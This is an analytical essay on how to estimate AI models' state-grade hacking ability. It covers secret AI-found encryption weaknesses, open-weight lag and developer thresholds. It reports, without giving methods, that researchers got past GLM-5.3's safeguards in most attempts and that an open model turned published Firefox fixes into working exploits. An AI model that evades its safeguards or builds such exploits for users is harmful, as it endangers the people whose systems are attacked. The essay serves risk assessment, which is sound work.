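Since June, an executive order has let developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. In August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the NSA wanted access to all models, but Defense One notes that he didn't say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased one. The order forbids a compulsory licensing scheme, but the government may have more influence in practice. *The NSA's secret scramble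 to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

### A new secret about encryption

The closest modern parallel to IBM's silence about DES became public in December 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a standard cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The companies handled their next findings very differently.

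On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods and the exact dates.

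According to VandeHei, private talks about the findings had been going on since the summer, so the findings stayed secret for roughly three to six months. He reports that the companies haven't broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the administration asked them to pause the work. The NSA disputes part of this account (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

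In 2024 RAND expected only a few states to be able to break basic encryption, so private companies may now be approaching one of the rarest state powers. The companies told the NSA about the weaknesses, but that doesn't establish whether the agency already knew. It would want secrecy even if it had known for years, to keep China from finding out. With DES, too, it favoured silence about a technique to protect an advantage the country already had. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a report that the NSA has spent months running its own AI tests of encryption standards and guards the results closely.

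This secret will probably not last 16 years. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third group with a strong model could well do the same. The public also knows that there is something to find, which it didn't know in 1974.

### China's agencies

Much less is public about which models China's intelligence agencies can use. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught using Claude Code in 2025 presumably found it better or more convenient than the alternatives. The agencies can also run open-weight models privately. The leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in AISI's hacking tests, so a Chinese agency with enough computing power should be no further behind than that.

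China's agencies could be closer to the leading American developers than its open-weight models suggest. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so the agencies may be able to use Chinese companies' unreleased models. They could also steal an unreleased American model. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials fear China could steal American companies' work on encryption. Stealing a model's weights could give Chinese agencies the same model as its developer within days, but outsiders would still estimate China's ability from the open-weight models.

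## How should the signals be weighed together?

Intelligence agencies often have to judge foreign capabilities they can't observe directly. Outsiders can use some of the same methods to judge AI and learn from the agencies' mistakes.

### Indications and warning

During the Cold War, Western agencies developed a practice called indications and warning. Analysts list in advance what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as calling up reserves, moving ammunition forward or sending diplomats' families home. They then check regularly which of these have happened. The list makes inconvenient signs harder to explain away and helps analysts notice when an expected sign is missing.

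The practice can fail in both directions. In early October 1973, Israeli military intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing and knew that Soviet families were leaving both countries. Its leaders still thought war was unlikely because they believed Egypt wouldn't attack until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli airfields, but Egypt attacked without them. Israel had also gone on a costly alert that spring for a war that didn't come, which made its leaders slower to mobilise in October. Someone who thinks AI can't breach hardened targets until it learns to stay hidden for months could make a similar mistake, because an attacker who needs only one afternoon inside a network can do without that skill.

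The KGB made the opposite mistake. From 1981, it told its officers in Western capitals to look for preparations for a nuclear attack, such as lights in government offices at night. Some officers didn't believe in the danger but reported these signs because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports added to Moscow's fears. AI results can mislead in a similar way, because developers now search Linux for flaws much harder than they did two years ago and would have found more even if the models had improved less.

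### Likelihood ratios

The KGB's officers should have asked how often ministries leave their lights on in peacetime. A likelihood ratio expresses this kind of comparison as a number. For AI, it is the chance of seeing a signal if AI has state-grade ability, divided by the chance of seeing it if AI does not. If a certain exploit result would appear 60% of the time with the ability and 20% of the time without it, the ratio is 3. If the result fails to appear, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or one half, which is evidence against the ability. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

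The numbers in this example are invented. Someone starts with a 20% belief that AI has state-grade ability, which is odds of 1 to 4. A developer then publishes a discovery result and an exploit result, each with a ratio of 3, and a government tester publishes a range result with a ratio of 2. If the three results are independent, the ratios multiply, and the odds become 18 to 4, or about 82%. But the exploit result may add nothing to the discovery result, for example because any model that can find such flaws can also exploit them. In that case the odds are 6 to 4, or 60%.

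| Evidence so far | Belief if the results are independent | Belief if the exploit result adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Discovery result | 43% | 43% |
| Discovery and exploit results | 69% | 43% |
| All three results | 82% | 60% |

Most real cases fall in between. The right ratio for the exploit result is the one that applies once we know the discovery result. If that ratio is 1.5, the final probability is 69%.

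US intelligence agencies made this error before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with serious consequences. They believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. They had almost 100 reports from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up.

### Three results from one model

In April 2026, outsiders learned that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, produced exploits for Firefox and become the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on the model's hacking skills in one article, but even a very long list of such results would mostly reflect the fact that the model had become much better at reasoning about code.

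The discovery and exploit results overlap most, since the same company produced both and they rely on much the same skill. The range result deserves more weight of its own because AISI had no product to sell and its range tested more than exploit-writing.

The three results also share a limitation, because none of the tests required the model to avoid defenders. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that AI has state-grade ability, a 20% chance that it is excellent at exploits but too easily detected to breach a monitored network, and a 60% chance that it is neither. Results like these can rule out the third possibility. But we would see them under either of the first two, so those stay equally likely, and our belief in state-grade ability can't rise above 50% however many such results appear. Telling the two apart requires a different kind of evidence, such as Irregular's finding that GPT-6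 Astra had barely improved at evasion, which favours the second possibility.

### Correcting for lag

A capability should be dated earlier than the signal that reveals it. For example, AISI's December announcement that GPT-6 Astra could solve Zero Energy is evidence about what AI could do in early August, when OpenAI first warned about the model. Anyone who treated it as evidence about December would have been judging AI by what it could do almost four months earlier.

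A fixed delay hides more when progress is faster. If the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months, it grows by about 40% during a four-month delay. It grows by 80% if it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, and quadruples if it doubles every two months. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's models went from solving 27% of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 to 76% in November. In November, someone relying on the August figure would have thought the best models failed most of these challenges.

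Missing signals need the same correction for delay. If reports of attacks usually take about four months to come out, having seen none by early December is mainly evidence about the period up to August. The correction should be based on delays that have actually occurred, because someone who assumes an unlimited delay can believe in any secret capability.

### Who has the capability?

When an American company's model reaches a certain level of ability, the company can still control who uses it. That control does little to limit who has the ability once anyone can download the weights of an equally capable model. The time between the two events is therefore a rough measure of how long a frontier ability takes to reach any state that wants it.

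In October 2026, open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind Epoch AI's estimate. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on an index that combines many hacking tests. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored 162 and 165 in April. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

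This estimate counts back from October, although Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The gap between releases is four to five months, close to AISI's July estimate of four to seven. AISI found a gap of four months on short tasks and almost seven on its ranges, so open-weight models may be further behind on long attacks than on single skills.

The gap could also be larger than it looks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests of general ability and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Models may do better on public tests because developers can prepare for them. If the same were true of hacking, the gap of six to seven months would really be about 12 to 14.

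The table adds these gaps to three frontier results. The last column doubles Epoch AI's estimate.

| Frontier result | Starting date | After 4–7 months | After 6–7 months | After 12–14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones | 7 April 2026 | August to November 2026 | October to November 2026 | April to June 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra solves Zero Energy | 3 September 2026 | January to April 2027 | March to April 2027 | September to November 2027 |
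| Anthropic's research model builds five exploit chains | 27 October 2026 at the latest | February to May 2027 | April to May 2027 | October to December 2027 |

There is already some evidence on the first row. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three ranges. The ranges were new, so developers can't have had long to prepare for them. Moonshot released the weights in November, so the gap was about five months. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, and if it is at least as capable, the open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview arrived no later than the shorter estimates imply. The doubled estimate therefore looks too long for hacking. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

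The table's dates are best read as the latest likely ones for a capable state. A state could get a comparable model earlier by stealing weights, developing its own model or using a commercial one. To run an operation, a state needs more than a model with the same test score. It also needs servers that can hold almost 3 trillion parameters, which nearly any government could afford, and people who can choose targets and use what the model steals.

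What open-weight models can do also depends on the target. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. The attacks on the latest versions combined one of the fixed flaws with another that nobody had published. The researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments, and spent a similar amount on Chrome without success. Anthropic's research model could break into Chrome by then, so open-weight models were still behind in October, at least on browsers.

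### Moonshot's removal of attack material

A developer can try to make the gap longer for hacking alone. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that the public model wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and Kimi K3, from July, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

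The removal doubled the model's failures but erased only about a sixth of the improvement since July. If scores rose steadily over those three months, that is a setback of roughly two weeks. An attacker could switch to a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. The removal could matter more if every open-weight developer did the same, although a state with its own attack material could train the downloaded model on it.

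Moonshot also kept a version stronger than the one it released. If a Chinese agency can use the stronger version, public tests of the released weights understate what the agency has.

Other open-weight developers have held back less. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and her colleagues met no refusals. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that such abilities can no longer be kept from malicious users. That may be true in the long run, but a five-month delay still gives defenders time to fix flaws. So far, fixes have come slowly.

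### Thresholds and risk models

Developers set capability thresholds that specify in advance what they must do when a model reaches a certain level. With Astra, OpenAI paused work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements while the Critical level was still only a possibility. Acting before the evidence is certain puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe.

Google DeepMind allows for delay in another way, by setting alert thresholds below the level it considers dangerous so that it has time to prepare. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model crossed one of these thresholds for hacking, although Google judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

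Such thresholds apply only to a developer's own models, so OpenAI's rules did not require anyone else to act when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The thresholds also usually concern what a model can do, not how much damage would follow, so they give little guidance on how much a hospital or bank should spend on its defences.

In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI published nine quantitative risk models, each meant to estimate the damage from a different kind of attack. Each one breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts made these estimates from scores on two public hacking benchmarks. The risk models then combine thousands of random draws from the estimates to show the range of possible damage.

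For example, suppose 100 groups each make five attacks a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The yearly damage is $100 million. If AI doubles the number of groups, the number of attacks each group makes and the success rate, the damage rises eightfold, to $800 million. But if the experts inferred all three doublings from the same benchmark score, they counted one signal three times, and any error in that score affects all three factors. If the score overstates AI's usefulness and each factor is really 1.5, the damage is about $340 million.

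The risk models help show which assumption matters most, and their results are in units that people can compare with the cost of a defence. They are less useful for state attacks, because few public records show how often those attacks succeed and nobody can reliably price stolen military secrets. They also go out of date quickly. Leading AI models now solve almost all the tasks in Cybench, one of the benchmarks SaferAI used, so it can no longer measure how much newer AI models add.

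### False alarms and late action

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the delay and extra computing that acting early can involve. The company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing that the monitored models used. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays", though some of these resulted from the Hugging Face break-in rather than Astra's test scores. If Astra had turned out to be below Critical, OpenAI would have lost several weeks of research but kept the better security.

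Acting late can be much worse than acting early, because nobody can recall stolen or published weights. Suppose a security measure costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if AI had state-grade ability. It is worth buying if the probability of that ability is above 5%, so it hardly matters whether the probability is 60% or 82%. If the measure costs $700 million, the probability has to be above 70%, and someone who got 82% instead of 60% by counting one fact twice would buy it by mistake.

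Some false alarms do harm, though. A government that wrongly believes a rival has such AI might rush to build its own and take less care over safety. Limiting access to a model also keeps it from defenders. After several false alarms, people may ignore a real warning, as Israel's leaders did in 1973. These are good reasons to begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as a short pause or extra monitoring, and to ask for better evidence before taking drastic ones.

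Some defences take so long to put in place that even a prompt reaction comes too late. If a hospital needs nine months to replace its oldest systems and starts the day a frontier result comes out, an open-weight model with the same ability will probably be available two to five months before the hospital finishes.
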